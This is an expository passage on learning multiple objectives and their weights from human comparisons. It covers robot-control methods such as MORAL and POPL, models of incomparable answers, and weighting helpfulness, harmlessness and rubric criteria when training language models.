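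Researchers often imitate human error by flipping some of the answers at random. LEMUR performed reasonably well with up to 15% of answers flipped, while Pb-MORL deteriorated. But random flips don't imitate a person who regularly overlooks near misses. They are a mild form of error, since the better clip still wins 85% of the time and collecting more answers will reveal which clip is better.

Two of LEMUR's developers also served as teachers. One followed a written instruction to prefer fast running, and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each took under 30 minutes to answer 200 questions about pairs of short videos. An agent trained only on the first teacher's answers ran with long, bounding strides, and one trained only on the second teacher's answers moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. Adikari and colleagues judged that LEMUR's policy balanced the two preferences.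 They reported no numerical measure of success, and both teachers knew the method well, so the test shows only that LEMUR can learn recognizable behaviour from human answers.

### Demonstrations for the objectives, comparisons for the weights

LEMUR does not specify how to choose between teachers. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) learn the objectives from demonstrations and use comparisons to make that choice. They record which expert gave each demonstration. For each expert, they train an agent to imitate the demonstrations and a second network to distinguish the imitations from the originals. Training the two against each other produces a reward function that favours what the expert does.

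The reward functions then stay fixed, and a person's comparisons of the agent's runs determine only the weights. MORAL starts by treating all non-negative weights up to a maximum size as equally likely, and updates their probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model after each comparison. It looks for pairs of runs where either answer would rule out many of the remaining weights. To put the objectives on a similar scale, it divides each reward by the return the imitating agent earns on it.

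The algorithm is told which expert gave each demonstration, so it doesn't mix the experts' rewards. But each reward combines everything its expert cares about, and different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. Peschl and colleagues found that agents performed worse when retrained from scratch on the learned rewards, which suggests that those rewards depended on the situations the imitating agent had met.

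In one of their grid worlds, an agent had 75 steps to rescue six people and fight a fire. One program demonstrated rescuing people, and another gave 25 comparisons that put people first and the fire second. MORAL's agent saved 5.76 people on average and spent about 40 steps on the fire. Christiano and colleagues' method, with 1,000 comparisons, saved 5.62 people but spent only about 12 steps on the fire. MORAL also had the demonstrations and a hand-written reward for fighting the fire, which may explain much of its advantage.

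A second grid world contained vases that the agent could break. One simulated expert helped people and another cleaned floors, and both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues then answered 25 comparisons, always favouring the run with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer as training went on, because both learned rewards discouraged breaking them and no non-negative weights could reverse that. This protects against a malicious user, but it would also stop a well-meaning one from correcting a mistake that all the experts shared.

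Fixed rewards also have a drawback. When Adikari and colleagues ran MORAL on the hopping robot, its returns peaked partway through training and then declined, which they attribute to the agent behaving in ways that the demonstrations didn't cover.

The multi-objective inverse reinforcement learning method of Cherukuri and Lala also uses comparisons only to find the weights, since it needs the objectives' values in advance. To estimate d weights to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, they state that the number of comparisons needed is on the order of

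$$\frac{d\,\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The steps of their proof actually lead to ε⁴ in the denominator, although standard theory for logistic regression supports ε².

They tested the algorithm on a simulated thermostat that balanced energy use against comfort, with true weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The estimates averaged 0.23 and 0.77. The total error in the weights was almost the same for their algorithm (0.136) as for ordinary logistic regression (0.139). Their algorithm also resamples the data to produce a range of plausible weights, so it can offer several policies instead of one.

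### Groups that nobody labelled

Labelled comparisons often come with no record of who made them. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) try to serve groups of like-minded people without that record. They treat each comparison as a separate objective, which a candidate reward function meets if it ranks the two options as the person did.

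The algorithm, called POPL, starts with a random collection of candidates and repeats the following steps:

1. Shuffle the comparisons.
2. Keep only the candidates that pass the first comparison. If none pass, keep them all.
3. Continue down the list until one candidate remains or the comparisons run out.
4. Reshuffle and select again until there is a full new collection, then change each candidate slightly at random.

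Instead of using labels, POPL assumes that no reasonably simple reward function can satisfy the conflicting answers of different groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if people make no mistakes, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal with respect to the comparisons.

The reverse doesn't hold, since a Pareto-optimal candidate may not represent any group. Suppose the robot's speed group prefers A to D and B to C, while its safety group has the opposite preferences. A candidate with a weight on speed above 0.5 passes both of the speed group's answers, and one with a weight below one third passes both of the safety group's. A candidate with a weight of 0.4 passes one answer from each group, D over A and B over C. No candidate passes both of these and a third answer, so this one is also Pareto-optimal. If the collection held one candidate of each kind, a quarter of the shuffles would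 select the one that matches neither group.

POPL also doesn't identify which candidate suits a particular person. Doing so requires some group labels, which training doesn't need. In a simple simulation, the researchers matched candidates to groups using a set of answers known to come from the same group, equal in size to 2% of the training data.

POPL keeps complete reward functions, which is an advantage over the utility ranges of Siththaranjan and colleagues. Suppose half the customers like each of two stages of a delivery. Separate ranges for the two stages don't show whether the same half likes both, which would leave the other half with nothing they like. A set of complete reward functions can show this.

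In a simulation where two groups wanted an agent to use different doors, POPL found a policy for each group, while a method that repeatedly fitted policies to the pooled answers found a policy for only one. POPL also worked with human answers, in the chatbot test of helpfulness and harmlessness that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. The average of its reward functions made harmful choices 17.6% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a standard model. Scoring each response near the low end of POPL's range reduced the rate to 15.0%, still slightly above the earlier method's 13.4%, and with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness.

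### Objectives with names

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, start with descriptions of the objectives, whereas POPL's reward functions come with no description of what they measure. Given pairs of options, such as two films, a language model writes reasons someone might choose each one. It then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films or privacy for moral dilemmas.

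Next, the language model judges which of two options is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores. Another model represents every option as a list of 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, a regression finds the weighted sum of those numbers that best predicts the scores. The method then uses a person's choices only to estimate how much each dimension matters to them.

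The judgements about individual dimensions tie each name to its output, which comparisons of overall quality can't do. But the language model supplies both the list and the judgements, so the dimensions may reflect its errors, and the list may omit something that matters to a particular person.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices per person. Predictions based on the ten named dimensions were more accurate than those based on ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also did better for dilemmas than the ten unnamed dimensions along which the options varied most, and about equally well for films.

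Some participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw what it had inferred about them, for example that they liked emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its strength. The table shows how much these corrections improved accuracy over using the named dimensions alone.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
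| Confirm or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Change the strength | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The loss of 0.7 points was not statistically significant. The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices.

Unlike the studies with scripted teachers, these experiments tested predictions of real people's choices, but they didn't train an agent to act on those predictions. People can also prefer a corrected description of their preferences when it predicts their choices no better than the uncorrected one. In all four conditions with corrections, participants preferred the summary that included them, even in the confirm-or-remove group for films, where the corrections had not improved accuracy.

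## Letting people say that two options cannot be ranked

Stated weights and separate questions about each objective give the designers more information, but require more from the customer. The designers could instead keep asking which of two deliveries was better, but accept more answers. A customer who has watched policy A rush past people and policy D creep along safely might reply that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. Researchers call this answer incomparability. Christiano and colleagues left such pairs out of their data. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, by Simone Drago and colleagues, treats them as evidence of where the objectives conflict, and works out how much can be learned from them.

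### The completeness axiom

Completeness, the first classical axiom in Bowling and colleagues' list, rules out incomparability because it allows only preference or indifference between any two options. Any theory with a single utility needs this axiom, because two numbers can always be compared.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about the completeness axiom, which says that a person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Aumann (1962), *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it. Aumann considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Like the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but it is also hard to accept as a standard for how people should choose. A customer who can't say how much speed a unit of safety is worth has not obviously made a mistake. One of the theorems was false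 as first stated. In a correction under the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

Without completeness, a person's preferences form a partial order, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gave conditions under which a list of utilities can represent such an order. The person considers x at least as good as y when every utility on the list agrees:

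$$x \succsim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u_i(x) \ge u_i(y)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

A person then clearly prefers one option only if it Pareto-dominates the other. If all the utilities are equal, the person is indifferent, and if each option has a higher value on at least one utility, the options are incomparable. With speed and safety as the two utilities, a customer would prefer both B and C to E and decline to rank the other eight pairs of policies.

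*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved a similar result for lotteries, keeping the other standard axioms. Some utilities in the set that represents a person's preferences may rate two lotteries equally when the person strictly prefers one, much as a zero weight on an objective can hide an improvement in it. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) identified which preferences a set of utilities without such ties can represent.

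### Conflict, indifference and confusion

People may fail to choose for several reasons. A customer who watches two equally good runs of policy B is indifferent, and a small improvement to either run would make them prefer it. A customer who is torn between A and D would probably still be torn if A's speed rose from 10 to 10.1. A customer whose recording froze just before the robot reached a crowded corridor is confused, and a complete recording might help them choose.

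Treating incomparable options as ties leads to contradictions. A customer who ranks policies only by dominance can't rank B against A, or A against E. If both pairs were ties, B and E would have to be equally good, but B is faster and safer than E.

Drago and colleagues cite psychological evidence that conflict makes people reluctant to choose. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found in 1992 that people put off decisions more often when the options conflict more. In a 2022 study by Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, people who could defer a choice were more consistent than people who had to choose. But Ravi Dhar found in 1997 that people also defer more when options are similarly attractive, so a failure to choose doesn't prove that the objectives conflict.

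### A model with four answers

In what Drago and colleagues call comparison-based reinforcement learning, the teacher sees two runs and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they cannot be ranked. The teacher has a utility for each objective, and the chance of each answer depends only on **δ**, the list of differences in these utilities between the two runs.

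A reasonable model of the teacher should make a clear preference the most likely answer when one run is far better on every objective. "Equally good" should be most likely when the differences are close to zero, and "cannot be ranked" when one run is far better on some objectives and worse by the same large amount on the rest.

The extended Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score:

$$
\begin{aligned}
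h_{\text{first}} &= \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i, & h_{\text{second}} &= -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \delta_i,\\
h_{\text{equal}} &= \alpha, & h_{\text{unranked}} &= \beta + \gamma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the average of the differences, so the square root measures how much they vary across the objectives. The parameters α and β set how readily the teacher gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the teacher is to conflict. The probability of an answer is $e^h$ for that answer divided by the sum of $e^h$ over all four. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

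Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the values that Drago and colleagues gave their simulated teacher. Comparing B with A gives **δ** = (−3, 5). The differences sum to 2, which gives scores of 1 for preferring B and −1 for preferring A. The average difference is 1, so the spread is √(16 + 16) ≈ 5.66, and "cannot be ranked" scores 2.83. "Equally good" scores 1. The values of $e^h$ are 2.72, 0.37, 16.92 and 2.72, in that order, so the customer declines to rank the pair with probability 16.92/22.72, or about 74%.

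| First and second option | First better | Second better | Equally good | Cannot be ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | 68.2% | 0.5% | 15.2% | 16.2% |
| B and A | 12.0% | 1.6% | 12.0% | 74.5% |
| A and D | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 99.2% |
| Two equal runs of B | 17.5% | 17.5% | 47.5% | 17.5% |

In both of the last two rows, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split because A and D have the same total utility. Allowing four answers has the benefit of clearly distinguishing a conflict from a tie.

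### Why the loss cannot be convex

Designers can fit this model with the same kind of loss as the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With known features, the ordinary model's loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so any minimum an algorithm finds is the best one. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting their requirements has a loss that is convex in **δ** for every answer.

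Bianconi's *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback* has an earlier version of this result, with stricter requirements and a shorter proof. The proof starts with two identical runs, then makes the first one faster and less safe, or slower and safer, by equal amounts. When the changes are large in either direction, "cannot be ranked" must be almost certain, so the loss for that answer is close to zero. When the runs are still nearly identical, that answer must be almost impossible, so its loss is very large. The loss therefore peaks between two low points, which means it can't be convex.

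Drago and colleagues require only that the right answer be the likeliest, so they need a longer argument. They assume that all four losses are convex along the same line and derive a contradiction:

1. Far out in both directions, "cannot be ranked" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability approaches a limit above 1/4 and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends is flat, so this probability has the same value p along the whole line.
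2. "Equally good" must be likelier than p in the middle and less likely than p far out, so its loss rises in both directions. A convex curve that has started to rise keeps rising without limit, so the probability of "equally good" falls to zero at both ends.
3. Since "equally good" beats p in the middle, p is below 1/2. Far out, the two clear preferences share the remaining 1 − p, and neither can reach p, so both keep a positive probability. Their losses also level off at both ends, which makes these two probabilities constant as well.
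4. If three of the probabilities are constant, so is the fourth. "Equally good" is zero at the ends, so it must also be zero in the middle, where it should be the likeliest answer.

With one objective, the argument can't start, because no direction makes a run better on one objective and worse on another.

An algorithm may therefore stop at a minimum that isn't the best one. The guarantee for such a minimum includes an error that is proportional to the share of "cannot be ranked" answers and that more data doesn't reduce. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues avoid this by splitting the problem into convex pieces and solving each one. But the number of pieces grows very quickly with the number of features. With 25 features and 1,000 "cannot be ranked" answers, their upper bound is about 10⁴⁸ pieces.

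In practice the problem may be milder. Bianconi fitted a similar model ten times to 44,850 simulated answers about a small grid world, and the final losses all fell between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7. But that world had only three objectives, and fits with nearly the same loss can still recover different objectives.

Bianconi also tried a convex alternative, which gives "cannot be ranked" a constant score and leaves out "equally good". This is an existing model of ties with "tie" renamed "cannot be ranked", so it treats A and D like two identical runs. It was a much poorer match than the other models for the simulated teachers that recognized conflicts.

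### What the answers determine

Suppose the designers know only basic features of each run, and each objective is an unknown weighted sum of those features. Drago and colleagues show exactly what the four-answer model determines, given unlimited answers about a sufficiently varied set of pairs. For 25 features, the pairs must include at least 325 different feature differences.

The answers determine the summed utility. For B and A, the natural logarithm of 12.0% divided by 1.6% is 2, which is the sum of their differences in speed and safety. The model has no separate weights because the units of the objectives already include them.

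With two objectives, the answers also determine the product of γ and the gap between the objectives, but not either one separately. The mixed objectives from earlier, 0.6·speed + 0.4·safety and 0.4·speed + 0.6·safety, have the same sum as speed and safety and one fifth of the gap. With γ = 2.5 instead of 0.5, they give every pair the same four probabilities. The designers could exclude this version by requiring that a clear preference always be more likely than "cannot be ranked" when one option dominates, which limits γ to less than about 0.71. A range of scales would still remain. The answers also don't determine which objective comes first, but swapping the labels does no harm.

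This is still much more than ordinary comparisons determine. Once the designers choose a value for γ, only the order of the two objectives remains uncertain.

With three or more objectives, infinitely many alternatives remain even when γ is known, because the model uses only the sum and the spread of the differences. Rotating the objectives around the direction in which they all rise equally changes neither. For speed, safety and quietness, one such rotation replaces each objective with two thirds of the total minus the objective itself. The first learned objective is then

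$$-\tfrac13\,\text{speed} + \tfrac23\,\text{safety} + \tfrac23\,\text{quietness},$$

which rewards the robot for slowing down.

Drago and colleagues illustrated the difference on a five-by-five grid, using 5,000 answers from a simulated teacher in each of ten runs. With two objectives, reaching a target cell and reaching the top row, the learned rewards closely resembled the true ones. When they added a third objective, staying away from obstacles, part of its penalty appeared in the learned rewards for the other two.

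### Which part of the Pareto front survives

Equal weights on the learned objectives always lead to a policy with the highest summed utility, which for the delivery robot is B. Other weights are less reliable. With two objectives, a weight w on the first learned objective, if that is the speed-like one, is equivalent to a weight on speed of

$$\tfrac12 + c\left(w-\tfrac12\right), \qquad c = \frac{\gamma_{\text{true}}}{\gamma_{\text{assumed}}}.$$

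If the designers assume γ = 2.5 when the true value is 0.5, c is 0.2. Varying w from 0 to 1 then covers only weights on speed from 0.4 to 0.6, so the robot finds B but misses A, and D appears only as a tie at one end. If they assume γ = 0.1, c is 5 and the learned objectives conflict more than the true ones. Policy E then looks Pareto-optimal, although B is better on both true objectives. Drago and colleagues therefore advise choosing a γ at least as high as the true one. Every policy found with positive weights is then truly Pareto-optimal, but the ends of the front may be missing.

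With more objectives, this guarantee holds only when the learned weights are close to equal. For d objectives, they must be within $1/\sqrt{d(d-1)}$ of equal weights. That region contains about 60% of all possible weightings for three objectives, 30% for four and 13% for five.

Outside it, an agent can make a plainly bad choice. Suppose a robot with three objectives can stay parked, worth (0, 0, 0), or make a delivery worth (2, 2, 10). After the rotation described above, the delivery scores (2/3 × 14) − 10, or about −0.67, on the third learned objective, while staying parked scores 0. A robot that maximizes this objective alone stays parked, although the delivery is better on all three original objectives. Drago and colleagues prove that, with three objectives, no alternative can beat the chosen policy on every objective by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. In this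 example, that limit is 2.5.

They have no such limit for four or more objectives and describe their results there as vacuous, although the guarantee near equal weights still formally holds. The model also fails at four objectives because no value of γ meets both of its requirements. γ must be above 0.577 to recognize a conflict when three objectives improve and one worsens by the same amount, but below 0.577 to favour a clear preference when one objective improves and the others stay the same.

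### What the method assumes

The method requires the number of objectives to be known in advance. Drago and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since an engineer only has to know which criteria matter and tell the teacher. But a customer may care about something the engineer didn't list. Working out the number from the answers is hard, even if the answers contain no errors. The smallest number of objectives that can reproduce a finite partial order is called its order dimension, and deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. Bianconi notes that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can even approximate this number well. Drago and colleagues suggest comparing how well models with different numbers of objectives predict answers kept out of the training data.

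Assuming that the features are known may be a stronger assumption. In the grid world, the features were counts of visits to each cell, so they captured everything that mattered. A delivery robot has no complete list of features, and an unrecorded one such as noise can distort the learned objectives, just as a missing objective distorts fitted weights.

The third assumption is that people decline to choose because the objectives conflict. The parameter β can account for a constant tendency to decline, for example out of tiredness, but not for confusion that grows with the difference between the runs, which the model would count as conflict. A separate answer for "I couldn't tell from the video" would help if people used it correctly.

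No one has yet tested these assumptions on human answers. The simulated teacher in the grid world followed the four-answer model exactly, and Drago and colleagues leave mistaken or inconsistent teachers to future work.

### What a refusal reveals about the weights

A customer who prefers B to A has shown that their weight on speed is below 0.625. If they decline to rank the two, they haven't stated a trade-off, so we can't tell from this answer whether their weight is above or below 0.625.

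It can still provide information about a range of weights. With two objectives and β = 0, rearranging the scores shows that a clear preference is more likely than "cannot be ranked" only when every weight on speed between $\tfrac12-\gamma/\sqrt2$ and $\tfrac12+\gamma/\sqrt2$ favours the same option. For γ = 0.5, the range is 0.146 to 0.854. It includes 0.625, so the customer usually declines to rank B and A. A run that gained 10 units of speed and lost 1 of safety would be better for any weight above 0.09, which includes the whole range, so the customer would usually choose it. Refusals therefore show the width of the range, and the occasional clear answers show its centre.

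The robot still has to act on one weighting. If it chooses B for its summed utility, it is using the centre of the range, which the customer never endorsed as the right trade-off. There can also be little evidence for that centre. In the example, only about 14% of the answers comparing B with A express a preference, and fewer than 0.4% of those comparing A with D do.

Suppose a customer ranks options strictly by dominance and never makes a mistake. The range then runs from 0 to 1, and every refusal to rank a pair is compatible with every weight. A hospital and a warehouse could give identical answers about all ten pairs of policies, even though one would want D and the other A.

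This customer would reveal more about the objectives. The boundary between "better" and "cannot be ranked" lies where one objective stays level while the others improve. If the features are known and the customer is asked about every possible difference, these boundaries determine each objective up to its units, however many there are, as long as none is a positively weighted sum of the others. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four answers can identify only a limited number of objectives. The strict customer's case suggests that this limit comes at least partly from using a model in which answers depend only on sums and spreads.

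But we can't know the weights without knowing the units. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen's argument that someone with incomplete preferences may rationally choose any option that no other option dominates. For the delivery robot, that leaves A, B, C and D, and someone still has to choose among them.

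## Objective weights in the training of language models

Developers of chatbots face the same choice between objectives. A language model's value on an objective is its average score over many prompts.

Unlike a robot's delivery time, helpfulness and harmlessness can't be measured directly. Developers instead use learned scores, usually from a reward model fitted to comparisons, so in practice an objective is whatever its reward model scores highly. For example, Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, take their humour score from a classifier that separates humorous text from other text. They note that it rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations, so putting weight on humour also favours shorter replies.

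An objective can also be a criterion, such as "names the right city" or "ends politely", in a rubric, a checklist written for one prompt. A second language model, called the judge, scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores. The criteria differ from prompt to prompt, so one fixed list of weights can't cover them all.

In both cases, a developer can compute every objective's score for any response, so methods that need known rewards can run. But the scores are estimates in arbitrary units, and the meaning of a weight depends on those units.

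### Weights chosen by the user

Training a separate model for each set of weights would let users choose their own, but this takes a lot of computing for language models too. Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 hours on a high-end graphics processor to cover eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness on a 7-billion-parameter model.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, reduced this to one training run per objective. They start from a single pre-trained model, train one specialist for each reward, and average the specialists' parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the parameters of two specialists, the merged model is

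$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2,$$

and a user can change λ without any further training. It is not obvious that this should work. A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so a network halfway between two good ones could be useless. Averaging does fail for networks trained separately from scratch. Rame and colleagues attribute their success to the shared starting point, which keeps the specialists' parameters close together.

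The method rests on two working hypotheses. The first is that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores. This is the average score that would result from sending each prompt to a specialist chosen at random with the same weights. The second is that the merged models cover the whole Pareto front.

They tested this on news summaries, with one reward model for completeness and one for factual accuracy. The merged models' scores lay above the straight line between the specialists' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts. To compare merging with training a separate model for each weighting, they measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a lower figure is better. Merging scored 0.367 and separate training 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. Merging was therefore about as good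 as separate training and required only a fraction of the training.

Merged models, however, are never trained on the intermediate trade-offs. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, trains one model on all of them by writing the weights into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Envelope Q-learning similarly gives its network the weights as an input.

The developer then has to decide which weights to practise on. When Lee and colleagues drew them from fixed distributions, concentrating on nearly equal weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO therefore adjusts the distribution during training by repeating three steps:

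1. Draw weights for a small batch of prompts, generate responses and compute their weighted scores.
2. Shift the distribution towards weights that led to low scores.
3. Draw weights for a larger batch from the new distribution, and update the model to raise its weighted scores.

In symbols, the model's parameters θ and the distribution's parameters α play against each other:

$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(\alpha)}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\theta}(\mathbf{w})\right],$$

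where $\mathbf{V}^{\theta}(\mathbf{w})$ is the model's value vector when the prompt states the weights **w**. The distribution moves towards weights with low scores, not towards weights where the model falls furthest short of what is possible. Some of the extra practice may therefore go to trade-offs that no model could do much better on.

The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of safety prompts. Bone Soups is a later version of merging in which each specialist trains on a mixture of rewards. Panacea trains one model on a fixed distribution of objective weights.

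| Method | Hypervolume | Score at the worst-served weights | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.95 |

MAESTRO also did best on humour and helpfulness. On summaries, its hypervolume was about the same as Bone Soups' (1.478 against 1.470), but its worst score across the weights was lower. Lee and colleagues explain that the two reward models for summaries score responses almost independently, which leaves little trade-off to learn.

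Some objectives may not need a user-set weight at all. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict this before training. They used multi-objective direct preference optimization, which trains one model per weighting from comparisons of helpfulness and a reward model for a second objective. Direct preference optimization treats β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is than the original to give a response as that response's reward. Let d be the difference in these logarithms between the preferred and rejected responses, and m the difference in their scores on the second objective. If the total reward is to be a weighted sum with weight w on helpfulness, then

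$$\beta d = w\,\Delta_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,m, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_{\text{help}} = \frac{\beta d-(1-w)\,m}{w}.$$

Training puts this $\Delta_{\text{help}}$ into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the helpfulness comparisons.

Before training, Tsoi and Dönmez measured how often the two objectives favoured different responses in the data (the conflict rate) and how strongly the starting model's scores on the two objectives were correlated. After training, they checked which weights had led the model to improve on both.

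| Helpfulness paired with | Source of ratings | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | People | 0.98 | 3% | At every weight |
| Coherence | People | 0.91 | 7% | At every weight |
| Complexity | People | 0.10 | 20% | At two of five weights |
| Verbosity | People | −0.16 | 23% | Only at w = 0.9 |
| Concision | People | 0.16 | 77% | Never |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.85 | 18% | Never |
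| Instruction following | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 16% | Never |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.81 | 19% | Never |

The measurements worked well for human ratings. Correctness and helpfulness rose together, so a control for trading one against the other would offer users a tradeoff that does not exist. Concision, however, conflicted with helpfulness.

The measurements on GPT-4's ratings suggested that the objectives were compatible, but training never improved both. The trained models had begun to produce long, repetitive responses, averaging up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated new responses from the same models with a limit on repetition, the length fell by more than half and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict may therefore have come from how the models generated text. The same reward model scored both sets of responses, so the higher scores could reflect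 better answers or just a tendency of the reward model to give repetitive text lower scores.

They also compared merging with direct training by training models at weights 0.2 apart and merging neighbouring pairs to approximate the models in between. The merged models' scores differed from those of directly trained models by an average of 1.11 for helpfulness and 1.18 for harmlessness. Using the nearest trained model instead gave average differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Merging was the better substitute overall, but the merged model scored well below the directly trained one on helpfulness when the weight on helpfulness was 0.9. Each model came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

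### Weights set by the developer

A developer who releases one model for everyone has to fix the weights in advance. These chosen values, called nominal weights, can differ greatly from the influence each objective has on training.

Suppose a model's responses to a prompt have helpfulness scores with a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer gives each objective a weight of 0.5. A response gains 1 point for being one standard deviation more helpful, but only 0.25 for being one standard deviation more harmless. The effective weights are therefore in the ratio 4 to 1, or 0.8 and 0.2.

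The spread of each objective's scores can change which response wins. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 2 and harmlessness scores have one of 0.5, a response that scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness is one standard deviation ahead on helpfulness, and one and a half behind on harmlessness, compared with a response that scores 1 and 0.75. With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, the first response still wins by 1.5 to 0.875. If the developer divided each score by its standard deviation before weighting, the second would win by 1 to 0.75.

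Adding a constant to a score has no such effect, since it raises every response equally. For the same reason, if all the responses to a prompt get the same score on an objective, that objective has no influence on that prompt, whatever its weight. MAESTRO converts scores to approximate ranks when it adjusts the distribution of weights, but it trains the model on the raw scores, so the percentages in its prompts are nominal weights too.

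Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, study how the effective weights of rubric criteria differ from their nominal weights. Their judge model scores each criterion as the log-probability of answering "yes" minus that of "no". A criterion's gain, $\Delta_k$, is the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A criterion with nominal weight $w_k$ then has an effective weight of $w_k\Delta_k$. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

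Suppose three equally weighted criteria have gains of 30, 20 and 10. One response meets the second and third, and another meets only the first. Apart from random error in the judge's scores, both receive (20 + 10)/3 = 30/3 = 10 points, although one meets twice as many criteria. Fan and colleagues split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i-R_j = B_{ij}+G_{ij}+E_{ij}.$$

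B is the difference if every criterion had the average gain, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the remaining error in the judge's scores. In the example, B is 20/3 and G is −20/3, so they cancel and E decides the ranking. If the first response had met the criteria with gains of 30 and 20, and the other had met only the one with a gain of 10, G would have been +20/3, doubling the margin given by B.

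Fan and colleagues rescaled the scores to give every criterion the same gain, but the rankings mostly got worse. To do this, they used the correct answers for each criterion, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. It rose in only one of the six combinations of dataset and scoring method, from 2.3% to 3.0%.

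One reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's error. A typical error of 5 points becomes 0.17 when divided by a gain of 30, but 0.5 when divided by a gain of 10. A large gain can also be a sign that the judge can tell clearly whether a response meets the criterion, and equalizing the gains discards that information. Unequal gains still do harm when they favour the wrong response. In the original rankings, 99.0% of pairs were ranked correctly when G favoured the better response, and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one. Fan and colleagues therefore limit how much any one criterion can contribute, and this ranked responses better than the other methods they tried. They define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets, so these results don't show whether the criteria deserve equal weight.

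*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, by Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), trains models on one class of criteria at a time instead of on a single weighted sum. The five classes are completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by experts, this method beat training on the weighted sum for all four model sizes tested.

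| Model size (parameters) | Score with a weighted sum | Score with one class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Lan and colleagues explain the gain by variance. If M classes have equal weights, the same variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between every two, the variance of their average is

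$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right).$$

For five classes with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.6σ². In their measurements, the variance among responses to the same prompt was 0.10 for the weighted sum and 0.16 to 0.20 for single classes. They argue that a narrower spread makes good responses harder to tell from mediocre ones. But their training algorithm divides each reward by the standard deviation for that prompt, so shrinking all the rewards equally would have no effect. The benefit may instead come from no longer letting a response's high reward on one class cancel out its low reward on another.

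The developer still chooses the order of the classes, which affected the results, and the criteria within each class still have weights.

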